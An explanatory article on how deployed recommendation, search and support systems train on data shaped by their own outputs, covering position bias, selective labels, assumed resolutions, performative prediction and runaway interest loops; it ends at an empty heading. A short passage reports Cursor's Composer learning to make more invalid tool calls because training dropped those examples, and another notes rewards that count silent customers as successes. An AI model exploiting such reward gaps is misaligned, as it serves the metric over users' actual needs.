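# Feedback loops from deployed recommendation and support systems on their own training data

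## How a deployed system comes to train on its own effects

A feedback loop in a machine-learning system is a cycle in which the system's outputs affect the data later used to update it. Video platforms, search engines, help-desk assistants and banks' decision aids can all contain one. Their operators collect people's reactions to what the system displayed and use them to improve the system. These reactions depend partly on what the system displayed, so it trains on its own effects.

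Suppose a staff member tells her company's automated help desk assistant that her VPN connection has failed since she changed her password. The knowledge base holds two plausible articles, one on resetting the VPN profile and one on deleting saved passwords. The assistant offers her the profile article, she clicks on it, and the software logs the click. The log entry is the same whether the article solved her problem or she read it, gave up and asked a colleague. A month later, the IT department trains a new version of the assistant on the log, which now holds one more apparent success for the profile article and nothing new about the other.

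The cycle has five steps: score, show, respond, record and update. First, a model gives each candidate a number, often an estimate of the probability that the person will click. Selecting among the candidates is called retrieval when they are documents or past cases, and routing when they are teams, experts or specialised models that could take the request. The system then shows the person the highest-scoring candidate. Each time a person sees an item is called an exposure. The person may respond with explicit feedback, a deliberate judgement such as a rating or a thumbs-down. Far more often the response is implicit feedback, behaviour that the operator reads as a judgement, such as clicking, accepting a draft or leaving the chat. The software records the exposure and response together if its designers set it up to log both. The update may be a retraining, which means fitting the model again,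 wholly or partly, on data gathered since its last version, or a much lighter change.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes this cycle in the system that placed ads on Microsoft's search engine Bing. A statistical model estimated the probability *q* that a user would click on a given ad in a given position. The system then looked for the page layout with the highest total of *b* × *q*, where *b* was the advertiser's bid, subject to minimum scores and some policy rules. Users never saw the scores, so a score could affect clicks only by changing the page. The resulting clicks became training data for later models. The engineers knew exactly how scores determined the page because they had written that code, but they did not know the function that turned a page and a user's intention into a click. Every such loop includes a function like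 this one, which nobody designed and the operator can only estimate from data.

### Where the record re-enters, and how fast

The simplest update changes only what the system can retrieve. A support system may keep a search index (a lookup structure over its documents) or a case memory (a store of solved tickets). When a technician closes a ticket and the software files the solution, the next search can return it. This requires no training, so the feedback loop can close within minutes. Click counts work the same way when the software stores them with each article and uses them to rank results.

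Developers can also use the record to retrain the router, which is usually much smaller than the models behind it and so takes less compute to retrain. OpenAI's August 2025 *GPT-5 system card* describes a router that sent each request to either a fast model or a slower one for harder problems. OpenAI trained it continuously on signals that included when users switched models by hand, how often they preferred particular responses, and measured correctness.

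Changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have traditionally come last and least often. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, wrote that most other providers of language models gave users a new model only every few months, while it released new versions of Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit, several times a day. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the full cycle for Cursor's coding model Composer, from collecting users' reactions to deploying new weights, took about five hours. Developers can therefore no longer count on slow retraining to give them time to notice a mistake before its effects enter the training data.

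### Drift, fixed bias and loops

Logs change from month to month for reasons unrelated to the system. If the VPN supplier redesigns its login window, the profile article goes out of date and fewer people find it useful, regardless of what the assistant has been showing. *Concept drift* is the term for a shift over time in the thing a model predicts. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) gives a pandemic and a financial crisis as examples of outside causes.

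Retraining does not create a feedback loop by itself. Pagan and colleagues point out that when cases enter the training data regardless of the system's decisions, the data set grows, but the decisions don't affect which cases it contains. For example, a help desk could have technicians label a random sample of all tickets without seeing the assistant's suggestions. The suggestions would not influence those labels, even if the help desk retrained the assistant on them every month.

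Bias can also enter the training data once and persist without a feedback loop. Suppose the first log came from an office where nearly everybody used Windows, so the assistant underrates articles about Macs. If later training data do not depend on what the assistant shows, the error will stay about the same size or fade as tickets from Mac users arrive. In a loop, the assistant seldom shows the Mac articles, so they get few clicks and may rank lower with each version. The two situations look identical on a single day. Comparing successive versions helps but is not conclusive, because a loop can also hold a bias steady or shrink it, and changes outside the system can enlarge one. A loop exists when what the system shows affects its later training data, so the test is whether those data would have been different had it shown something else.

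### Amplifying and damping feedback

Whether an error grows depends on how much of it each update passes on. Suppose the assistant overrates the profile article by 5 percentage points, and each new version's error is *k* times the previous one's. If *k* is 1.2, the feedback is amplifying, and the error reaches about 31 points after ten versions. If *k* is 0.5, the feedback is damping, and the error almost disappears over the same period.

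Feedback that reinforces an error and feedback that corrects it can act on the same article at once. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list, so if an overrated article appears there, a model that trains on clicks will push it higher. Some of those people will find the article useless and rate it thumbs-down, and a model that trains on ratings will push it lower. Whether the feedback reinforces or corrects the error therefore depends partly on which response the operator chooses to count.

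Engineers often call amplifying feedback "positive" and damping feedback "negative", which causes confusion because other writers use the same words for good and bad results. Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask whether a system converges to a stable state, and whether anyone would want that state. They also have technical reasons for this preference. Limits such as saturation can stop amplifying feedback from running away, since an article's share of clicks cannot exceed 100%. And a corrective response does not guarantee stability. With *k* = −1.2, every update corrects the error in the right direction but overshoots, so the assistant alternates between overrating and underrating the article, by a larger amount each time.

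### Direct and hidden loops

The help-desk loop is comparatively easy to see, because one model affects the selection of its own future training data. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers on maintaining machine-learning software, calls this a direct feedback loop and contrasts it with hidden loops, in which two systems influence each other through the world. In the paper's example, one system selects the products shown on a web page and another selects the reviews. Improving the product system changes what visitors click on, including how often they click on reviews. The review system then updates on the changed data, and its new selections affect clicks on products. The two systems can also belong to different companies. For example, two investment firms' stock-market models can affect each other through the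 prices at which they trade.

A help desk can have a hidden feedback loop between the system that suggests articles and the one that routes tickets. Better article suggestions let staff solve the easy problems themselves, so the tickets that reach the router become harder on average. The next version of the router is trained on these harder tickets and sends more tickets to senior technicians. Their solutions become new articles, which change the suggestions. The team that maintains the router sees only its own logs, where the effects of this loop look like drift with an outside cause.

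Hidden loops are thus easy to mistake for something else. Sculley and colleagues observe that feedback is also harder to detect and address when it builds up gradually, as it may when a model updates infrequently. At Bing, the difficulty came from people's habits, which changed gradually. Each page altered the satisfaction of one user and a few advertisers by a tiny amount, and Bottou and colleagues report that even at thousands of pages a second, these changes took a few weeks to add up to measurable effects. Meanwhile, immediate revenue could rise at the expense of users who were learning to ignore the ads.

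### Five places where a decision can act

Loops can also be classified by what the system's decision changes. Pagan and colleagues divide automated decision-making into stages: a person arrives, has certain characteristics, leaves measurable traces of them, receives a prediction and a decision, and produces an outcome that may enter the training data. They name five types of loop, each after the stage the decision affects. They checked this scheme against 24 papers on the subject.

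| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Non-native speakers abandon a voice assistant that misunderstands them, and later recordings come mostly from native speakers |
| Individual | The person's real interests or opinions | A news recommender shifts its readers' political views |
| Feature | The recorded description of the person | Viewing time, which a platform treats as a sign of taste, depends on what the platform suggested |
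| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A help desk learns whether an article works only after showing it to somebody |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A prominent position draws clicks from viewers with little interest in the video |

These types of loop can coexist, and they reach the training data in different ways. The model loop acts on that data by definition. An outcome loop closes only if the operator reuses the altered outcome, for instance in retraining. Sampling, individual and feature loops can run without retraining. For example, a reader's opinions may shift under a recommender that never updates. These three loops affect training once the operator collects data from the changed users or records and fits the next version to it. A remedy for missing cases in the log does nothing for readers whose opinions have shifted, so anyone describing harm from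 "the feedback loop" has to specify which path caused it.

People can also respond strategically, in what Pagan and colleagues call adversarial loops. An employee who discovers that the router prioritizes tickets containing the word "urgent" may start writing it in every ticket. This changes the recorded feature, though her problems are no more urgent than before.

The researchers compared the five by simulating a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and a single item to recommend. Each user's interest in the item was a number from 0 to 1, and in most runs it averaged 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other. The platform predicted each user's interest from past clicks, recommended the item when the prediction exceeded 0.5, and retrained after every round.

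In the sampling loop, users who received no recommendation left, and each replacement was more likely to come from whichever group was larger at the time. The less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89 within 10,000 steps. In the individual loop, interest polarised, though this follows almost directly from the modelling assumption that every recommendation raises a user's interest and every omission lowers it. The outcome loop caused lasting prediction errors. A recommendation itself made a click more likely, so predictions settled about 0.2 above true interest in the more interested group and about 0.2 below it in the less interested group.

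The remaining two loops reduced error. In the feature loop, both groups had the same average interest, but the platform initially underestimated one group's by 0.2. After 50,000 steps, new observations had removed the error. In the model loop, the platform learned only from users who saw the item. Its predictions quickly became accurate for the keener group but took far longer for the other, because few of that group's members received a recommendation. The users were simulated and followed simple rules, so the results cannot be used to estimate the size of any effect on a real platform. They do show that retraining on a system's own effects can correct a mistake as well as entrench one, even within the same small simulation.

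### Loops built on purpose

Companies train deployed systems on data from their own use because this can correct the systems' mistakes. The industry calls a feedback loop built deliberately for this purpose a *data flywheel*. More users supply more reactions, the reactions improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. Companies also have reason to retrain because a system that is never updated becomes outdated as the world changes.

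Companies train on live use partly because it produces so much data. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025, and Cursor had a record of which suggestions programmers accepted and rejected, without paying anyone to label them. Live use is also more realistic than the simulated environments in which companies usually train coding models. Jackson and colleagues explain that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person who directs it, and training on live use removes the need to simulate that person. It also suits a model to the particular population that uses it, and the Cursor team hopes to tailor Composer to individual organisations this way.

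The company reports gains from both loops. Cursor announced that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the model had as many occasions to make a suggestion, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. For Composer, Jackson and colleagues compared versions in live use through A/B testing, in which different users receive different versions. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These figures are modest and come from the vendor, but they were measured with real users.

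Given such results, it is more useful to ask when a loop improves or harms a system than whether to have one. The Cursor team argues that raising the reward, the score that training tries to increase, yields a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. Much can go wrong in meeting that condition, and one of the team's own failures began at the recording step. Composer works partly by issuing tool calls, commands that read files or run programs. The training software at first discarded every example that contained an invalid call. Failing a task with valid calls was penalized but making an invalid call was not, so training made invalid calls more common on tasks the model was likely to fail. The engineers fixed the loop by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

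## What the log records and what it leaves out

Cursor's engineers fixed Composer's training by keeping examples that their software had been discarding. Most gaps in a deployed system's log are harder to fill, because the missing responses never happened. People can't click on an article that the help desk assistant didn't offer, and they respond to only some of the articles it does offer. A company with 500 employees and 2,000 articles has a million possible employee-article pairs. If each employee has seen 20 articles, the log can hold responses for at most 1% of those pairs.

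A log that small would still be useful if it were a random sample, like an opinion poll, but the reasons a response is missing are often related to what it would have been.

### Ratings that people choose to give

*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. Listeners could rate songs from one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what their station played. In 2006 the researchers asked listeners to rate ten songs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, then compared these ratings with the ones the same people had already given to songs from the pool in ordinary use. For the 5,400 participants in the main analysis, four-star and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. About 1,700 ratings of the same song by the same person appeared in both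 sets and mostly agreed, so the participants had not simply become stricter.

A rating reaches the log only if the listener hears the song and then decides to rate it. When Marlin and colleagues asked about that decision, about 94% of participants said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. The researchers also estimated that the probability of a rating being recorded was 22.5% for a song the listener would give five stars and 1.4% for a song she would give one star. People said they rated hated songs nearly as often as loved ones, so their choices about rating cannot explain most of this sixteenfold gap. Exposure is the more likely explanation, since the stations mostly played people songs they already liked.

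These filters can badly distort an average. Suppose 1,000 listeners would give a song one star and another 1,000 would give it five, so its true average is 3. At the estimated rates, the log would contain about 14 one-star and 225 five-star ratings, with an average of 4.8.

The filters also make predictions less accurate. The researchers trained models on the ratings people had chosen to give and tested them on the random songs. A model that ignored the filters was wrong by 1.21 stars on average, while one that included the estimated recording rates was wrong by 0.71. Testing on a held-back part of the ordinary log can hide such errors, because the test ratings went through the same filters. Making the model that ignored the filters more complex improved its fit to the log but slightly worsened its predictions for the random songs.

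The improvement to 0.71 required information from outside the log. Marlin and colleagues had estimated the recording rates from 400 other participants' ratings of randomly chosen songs. When the model learned the rates during training, with those estimates only as a starting guide, it still did better than the model that did not account for the filters, but it did not come close to 0.71. The participants were volunteers on one radio service, so the exact rates are weak evidence about other products.

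### Clicks and position

Clicks are far more plentiful than ratings, but they depend on where an item appears. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, use a simple model of a person reading a list of search results. She clicks on a result if she looks at it and finds it useful, so

P(click) = P(looked at) × P(useful).

The chance that a searcher looks at a result depends only on its rank. Suppose people look at rank 1 in 80% of searches and at rank 3 in 30%. Article A is useful to 30% of the people who search for help with their VPN, and article B to 50%. The table shows the clicks each article would receive in both orders.

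| Order | Article | Looked at | Useful | Clicks per 100 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at rank 1, B at rank 3 | A | 80% | 30% | 24 |
| | B | 30% | 50% | 15 |
| B at rank 1, A at rank 3 | B | 80% | 50% | 40 |
| | A | 30% | 30% | 9 |

Whichever article the assistant first puts on top, A or B, gets more clicks, so the data appear to confirm the initial order. If the assistant starts with A, the worse article, on top, a model fitted to clicks keeps it there.

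The missing clicks are just as hard to interpret. With A on top, 85 of every 100 searches end without a click on B. In 70 of them the person never looked at B, and in the other 15 the person looked at B and rejected it. The log records all 85 the same way. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) calls this ambiguity the characteristic problem of click data.

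Collecting more clicks does not correct the ranking. After 100,000 searches, A has about 24,000 clicks and B about 15,000, so the model produces the same wrong order with higher statistical confidence. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel found the same problem using simulated clicks on real search data. A standard ranking method that used the clicks without adjustment did no better with five times as many, while a version that adjusted each click for the chance that the user had looked at the result kept improving.

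They also measured the effect of position on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, before showing each list, they swapped the top result with one at a random rank from 1 to 21. Because the same documents appeared at different ranks, differences in their click rates reflected position, not quality. After smoothing, the estimated chance that a person looked at a result fell to about 12% of its value at the top. Engineers call this kind of probability a propensity.

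That estimate attributes the whole decline to whether people look at a result, but position also affects which results they click after looking. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eyes of Cornell University students as they answered questions using Google. The students looked at the top two results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. The first result might have been better, so the researchers asked judges to compare the results and secretly swapped Google's top two for some students. When the judges preferred the lower of the two results and the student clicked on only one of them, the student chose the upper result in 5 of 7 cases with Google's original order and in 10 of 17 with the swapped order. The researchers concluded that people trust the search engine's ranking, and they called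 the effect trust bias. The counts are small, and this phase of the study had usable eye-tracking data from only 16 students.

A correction based on rank alone can therefore miss part of the bias. Trust changes the second factor in the formula, and *Multi-Feature Integration for Perception-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2023) points out that the first often depends on more than rank.

Clicks still carry information about quality. When the 2005 study reversed Google's results, the average rank of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, so students did search further down the reversed list. They also clicked on results that the judges rated lower. A click on the VPN article may mean only that the other suggestions were worse.

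For this reason, Joachims and colleagues suggested reading clicks as comparisons. If someone skips the second result and clicks on the third, she probably prefers the third. These comparisons matched the judges' preferences 81% of the time in the first phase of the study, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. But they arise only when a person goes against the displayed order, so a model trained on them alone tends to reverse the list, as Joachims and colleagues noted in their 2016 paper.

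### Silence counted as success

A chat assistant usually gives one answer instead of a list, so there may be nothing to click on. Many customers read the answer and leave, either because they got what they needed or because they gave up, and few tell the chatbot which.

Some vendors count both groups as successes. Intercom's Fin is an automated agent that answers customers' questions for other companies, and Intercom charges those companies $0.99 for each resolution, whether "confirmed" or "assumed". *Fin pricing* defines a resolution as confirmed if the customer replies with something like "that helped", and as assumed if she leaves after Fin's answer without asking for more help. Inactivity for 24 hours counts as leaving. According to the page, a frustrated customer who just leaves is also an assumed resolution, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes her to a person. SparrowDesk,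 another vendor, also counts 24 hours of silence from a customer as an assumed resolution.

Suppose that out of 100 chats, 40 customers confirm that the answer worked, 30 leave silently and 30 ask for a person. The true success rate could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the silent customers got a working answer, to 70%, if all of them did, and the log doesn't show where in that range it falls. Intercom's rule would give 70%, while counting only confirmations would give 40%.

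The bottom figure is probably too low, since satisfied people also leave without confirming that the answer helped. In *How do you improve your confirmed resolution rate?*, a post on Intercom's community forum, a client who had looked through its conversations estimated that at least a third of assumed resolutions were correct answers that nobody had confirmed. If that held in the example, the true rate would be at least 50%. This is one client's impression, though, and confirmations can be wrong too, as when a customer thanks the assistant and finds out the next day that the fix did not last.

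Vendors have added checks that remove some false successes. Intercom cancels a resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, and it does not count a chat in which Fin asked a clarifying question and got no reply. Other false successes are still counted. Sher writes in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a customer who asks for a person can count as resolved if the client has set Fin to collect information first and the customer stops replying without providing it. *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), another forum post, points out that the cancellation rule misses anyone who later emails or phones instead. A client asked Intercom to report how often customers make contact again after an assumed resolution, and the forum lists that request as released.

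Zendesk, a competitor, uses a language model to check from the conversation whether the agent met the customer's request. This can catch an irrelevant answer, but the conversation ends when the customer leaves, so it cannot show whether her VPN worked afterwards. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* also describes automatic replies that suggest articles, where a click on the article followed by 72 hours without a further reply can count as a resolution. The employee who read the VPN article, gave up and asked a colleague would meet those conditions.

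The definition of success matters for training as well as for billing. Doyle (2025), writing for Intercom, says the company trains its own models on anonymised logs of Fin's conversations. The news site VentureBeat reports that this training included reinforcement learning, in which the model learned from rewards based on real resolution outcomes. By the time Intercom published *Announcing Fin Apex*, the resulting model was handling almost all of Fin's English chats and emails. If assumed resolutions are rewarded as successes, an answer that makes customers give up gets the same reward as one that solves their problem. Intercom also does not train on conversations between customers and human staff, so when Fin fails and a person finds the solution, that solution stays out of the training data.

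### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

In the chat example, the customer doesn't report the outcome. In other systems, an earlier decision prevents the outcome from occurring. A judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether he would miss his trial date, and a bank must lend to an applicant to learn whether she would repay. Researchers call outcomes that depend on an earlier decision in this way *selective labels*, where a label is the outcome a model learns to predict. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes.

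Judges may decide whom to release using information that the data leave out. Suppose 100 defendants have identical criminal records. The judge releases the 60 who came to the hearing with relatives, and 6 of them later fail to appear. A model trained on the outcomes of those 60, with only criminal records as input, would predict a 10% risk for all 100. Nobody knows what the other 40 would have done, so the true rate could be anywhere from 6% (if all of them would have appeared) to 46% (if none would have). *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading tests of the algorithm.

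Analysts can get a single number by assuming that, among people with the same record, the judge's choice is unrelated to the outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact results under that assumption and the condition that every kind of case has some chance of either decision. Without the assumption, it offers only partial answers, such as the range from 6% to 46%. In the example, the relatives break the assumption, and adding more defendants would not narrow the range.

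The condition about every kind of case often fails too. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that when experts find a type of case easy and always decide it the same way, its outcomes may never appear in the data. If judges detain everyone accused of a certain offence, the court has no record of how they would have behaved on release. Likewise, an article that the assistant never shows can't be clicked, however useful it is, so no reweighting of past clicks can recover its quality.

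Medicine has an older version of the problem, called verification bias, which arises when doctors send only some patients for the definitive test that confirms a diagnosis. Suppose 200 patients have a disease, 100 with severe symptoms and 100 with mild ones, and a screening tool flags 90 of the severe cases and 40 of the mild ones. If doctors send only the severe cases for the definitive test, the tool appears to detect 90% of cases, but it actually detects 65%.

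Selective labels become part of a feedback loop when a model's predictions influence the decisions that produce its next training data. The new data can then be used to correct only one kind of mistake. When a bank's model wrongly approves an applicant, she defaults, and the next version is trained on that loss. But if the model rejects an applicant who would have repaid, the bank never observes the repayments, so the next version gets no new evidence that the rejection was a mistake.

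## What repeated retraining does to a small initial difference

Gaps in the log can let a mistake persist. Whether retraining also enlarges it depends on how the system uses past responses to decide how often to show each item. In the simplest case, two articles are equally good, and everyone who sees either one clicks on it. Suppose that, by luck, the first already has two clicks and the second has one.

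Picture the log as an urn with two red balls and one blue. For each request, the assistant draws a ball at random, shows the article of that colour, and puts the ball back with another of the same colour to record the click. It therefore shows each article in proportion to its past clicks. There is a 2/3 chance of drawing red, which raises red's share of the balls to 3/4, and a 1/3 chance of drawing blue, which lowers it to 2/4. Red's expected share after the draw is

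(2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 2/4) = 2/3,

the same as before, and this holds for every later draw too. On average, the lead does not grow. It does not shrink either, so retraining never corrects the initial luck.

Two thirds is red's average share over many possible histories. In any single history, the share fluctuates at first and then settles, and with only three balls at the start it can settle almost anywhere. The blue article ends up ahead in a quarter of histories. If the urn starts with 200 red balls and 100 blue, red's share usually ends within about 5 percentage points of two thirds, so early clicks affect the final share much more than late ones.

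Now suppose the articles and readers stay the same, but the assistant always shows the article with the most clicks. The red article receives every new click, and after 97 more requests it has 99% of the total.

### Labels from people and labels from models

The same contrast appears when a model's outputs become training data for its successors. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a website that suggests tags for photos. Some users accept the suggested tags, others type their own, and the developer later trains a new model on both. The paper also mentions a real case in which Google researchers began to watermark a translation model's outputs because they worried it would train on its own translations from the web.

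In the researchers' formal version, the first model trains only on examples that people have labelled. In each later round, people label some new examples, the current model labels others, and the developer trains a new model on all the examples collected so far. The researchers track one statistic of the labels, such as the share of pictures of female health workers that are labelled "nurse".

Their condition for stability is *consistent calibration*. Ordinary calibration means that predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies. A training method is consistently calibrated if its models reproduce the chosen statistic of their training data to within a margin δ. This must hold however the examples are labelled, because the labels shift from round to round. If the margin also does not grow as the data set does, the statistic never moves further from its value in the original human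 data than

δ / *h*,

where *h* is the share of each round's new examples that people label. With a δ of 2 percentage points and people labelling 20% of new examples, the limit is 10 points.

The excess reaches a limit because the human labels offset what the model adds. Suppose the training data already overstate the share of nurses by 8 points. The model adds 2 more, so its labels are 10 points too high. These make up 80% of the new examples, and the rest are human labels with no excess, so the new examples are 8 points too high on average, the same as the existing data. Without human labels, there would be no such limit.

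Taori and Hashimoto tested this in three simulated loops. In the first, an image classifier started with 50,000 pictures, half of them of dogs, and received 5,000 more in each of 90 rounds. When the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share it classified as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. When it labelled 50%, the share rose by 0.3 points. Accuracy improved by 1.6% and 2.4% respectively as the data set grew, so a developer watching only accuracy would have missed the shift.

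The second task was to label activities and the people performing them. The researchers looked at activities in which 60% to 80% of the pictures showed women. Women made up about 70% of the people in these pictures, but the first model already labelled 90% as female. With such a large initial error, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it doesn't constrain the result. After 16 rounds, the model labelled 97% as female when it supplied 80% of the new labels, and 95% when it supplied half. In activities where men predominated, its share of female labels fell below 10%. Supplying half of the new labels by hand did little to limit the bias because the training method exaggerated it so strongly.

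In the third loop, a small language model, GPT-2, completed sentences. The nurse example shows why the outcome depended on how the researchers chose the model's words.

### Sampling and taking the top answer

Suppose two thirds of the health workers in the training data are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most probable label will label every new picture "nurse", as in the urn model where the more common outcome takes over completely. A model that samples, choosing "nurse" with probability 2/3 and "doctor" with probability 1/3, keeps the original proportions on average.

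The top answer is right for 67% of these pictures, while sampling is right for only 56% (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9). The most accurate response to each person therefore distorts the next data set most. Sampling meets the stability condition because, if a model has learned the probabilities to within δ, labels drawn from them will match the data's proportions to within δ.

For the language model, the researchers compared nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the most probable ones, with beam search, which looks for the most probable whole sentence. One sign of repetitive text was the number of quotation marks per completion. Over 13 rounds, it rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam search result exceeded the theoretical limit, which rests on a condition that beam search does not meet. Toxicity, as measured by a separate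 classifier, stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search. The original data were 23% toxic, so the loop with beam search moved the model further from the original data, in a direction most people would welcome.

The image classifier also always gave its top answer, yet it remained stable. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to distributional generalization, the conjecture that a classifier that fits its training examples exactly behaves like a sampler on cases it cannot tell apart. Its labels across many similar pictures would then reproduce the proportions in the data. To test the idea, they trained the language model five times as long, until it nearly memorised its examples. With beam search, the final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. However, the model became much worse at predicting new text, and a quarter of the five-word sequences it wrote came straight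 from the training data, so the result is more useful as evidence for the explanation than as a remedy.

### When predictions change outcomes

In Taori and Hashimoto's theory, the model changes the labels but not which photos people take. Many predictions also affect the outcome they predict. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A hospital's warning can make the predicted outcome less likely if doctors respond with treatment. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative and work out when repeated retraining on the resulting data converges.

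Let θ be a model's parameters, and let *D*(θ) be the distribution of the data that the operator would collect while using that model: which cases would arise, with what outcomes, and how often. This distribution depends on the model, whereas ordinary learning theory assumes it is fixed. To retrain, the operator collects data from *D*(θ), finds the parameters with the smallest average error on that data, deploys the new model, and repeats the process.

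*D* is ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε units. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into another.

Two further numbers describe the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training minimises. The number γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards, and a large γ means that the data pin down the best parameters firmly. The number β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If

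ε < γ/β,

this factor is below 1, so models with different starting points move closer together and retraining converges to a single result.

Suppose the assistant predicts an article's clicks for the next month, in hundreds, and displays the article more prominently when the prediction is higher. Without any promotion the article would get 100 clicks, and each predicted click brings in ε more. If the current prediction is θ, the next one will be

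1 + εθ.

With squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that ε be less than 1. If ε is 0.5 and the first prediction is 0, the sequence runs 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approaches 2, with each retraining halving the remaining distance. If ε is 1.2, the sequence runs 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64 and grows without limit. Here ε plays the same role as the multiplier *k* in the example of the overrated article.

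A loop that converges can still be harmful. When it converges at 2, the model predicts 200 clicks and the article gets 200, so a test on fresh data would show no error, even though half of those clicks happen only because of the promotion.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. If the loss has a slope but no curvature, the parameters can jump between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the feedback. Retraining can also fail when people react abruptly to predictions. Suppose an app predicts a traffic jam, so all the drivers avoid that road and it stays clear. The next version learns from that day and predicts a clear road, so the drivers return and cause a jam. Retraining alternates between the two predictions, and each is wrong as soon as people act on it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives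 the same three conditions for convergence.

### Stable models and optimal models

A model is *stable* if it is the best model for the data its own use produces, so that retraining on those data returns the same model. It is *optimal* if no other model, once in use, would have a smaller error on the data that its own use produces. In the click example the stable model is also optimal, because its prediction of 2 is exactly right. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models generally differ.

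Their example can be restated with two equally large groups of customers. Without any influence from the model, 65% of the first group and 35% of the second would buy a product. The model predicts 50% plus θ for the first group and 50% minus θ for the second, and the true rates move by a quarter of θ in the direction of the prediction.

| Model | θ | Prediction for the first group | Share of the first group that buys | Average squared error |
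|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.2 | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Optimal | 0.3 | 80% | 72.5% | 0.205 |

The optimal model exaggerates the difference between groups, and its predictions are wrong on average. It still has the smaller error because the exaggeration pushes each group's purchasing behavior closer to certainty, which makes individual purchases easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, not to whether anybody is better off.

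Retraining does not lead to this optimum. If the operator starts with θ at 0.3, the next version has 0.225, and later ones approach 0.2. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when ε is small compared with γ and the loss does not change too fast with the data. An operator who only retrains therefore loses little accuracy when feedback is weak.

### Interests that run away

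Repeated exposure may also change what a person likes. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) represent a user's interest in an item as a number, positive if she likes it and negative if she does not. They call the system degenerate if her interests can move arbitrarily far from their starting values.

In the simplest version of the model, each exposure multiplies the interest by a constant and adds another constant, the same form as 1 + εθ. The interest settles if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1 and generally runs away if it lies outside that range. In a version that allows for chance, the interest always has some probability of rising when it is above a certain level and some probability of falling when it is below that level. If the system keeps showing the item, the interest will sooner or later move beyond any bound, though it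 may come back. It never comes back if single steps have a maximum size and the average step, far from the middle, is outwards by at least a fixed amount.

Under these conditions, the recommender can affect only the speed of the process, unless it eventually stops showing the item. Jiang and colleagues simulated one user and 100 items, with five shown at each of 5,000 steps. Each time the user clicked or didn't click, her interest shifted by up to 0.01. They compared a system that chose at random, two standard learning methods that also try out uncertain items, and two "oracles" with perfect information about her. One always showed the items she currently liked most, and the other showed those whose appeal would grow fastest.

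All the systems except the random one soon concentrated on about five items. The oracles drove interests to extremes fastest, so a more accurate model did more damage here. Adding a little random noise to the first oracle's choices sped the process up, because the noise led it to items whose appeal grew faster than that of its initial choices. Larger amounts slowed the process down.

A growing pool of items helps because it lets the system limit repetition. A system that makes endless recommendations from a fixed pool must show at least one item infinitely often. If it displays five items at each step and shows each at most 100 times, it needs a new item every 20 steps. The pool must therefore grow in proportion to the number of recommendations.

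Adding new items does not stop the drift if the system ignores them. In the simulations, Thompson sampling, one of the two learning methods, needed the pool to grow proportionally to stop the drift. Random selection and the other learning method, which always tried unseen items first, stopped it even with slower growth. Under both oracles, the drift continued at every growth rate tested. A large but fixed pool only delayed the drift for the two learning methods.

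The runaway growth in interests follows largely from the rules of the simulation, so the comparison between systems is more informative. Although an interest score can grow without limit, growth beyond 5 hardly changes what the user does, because in this model the chance of a click is already above 99% at that score.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

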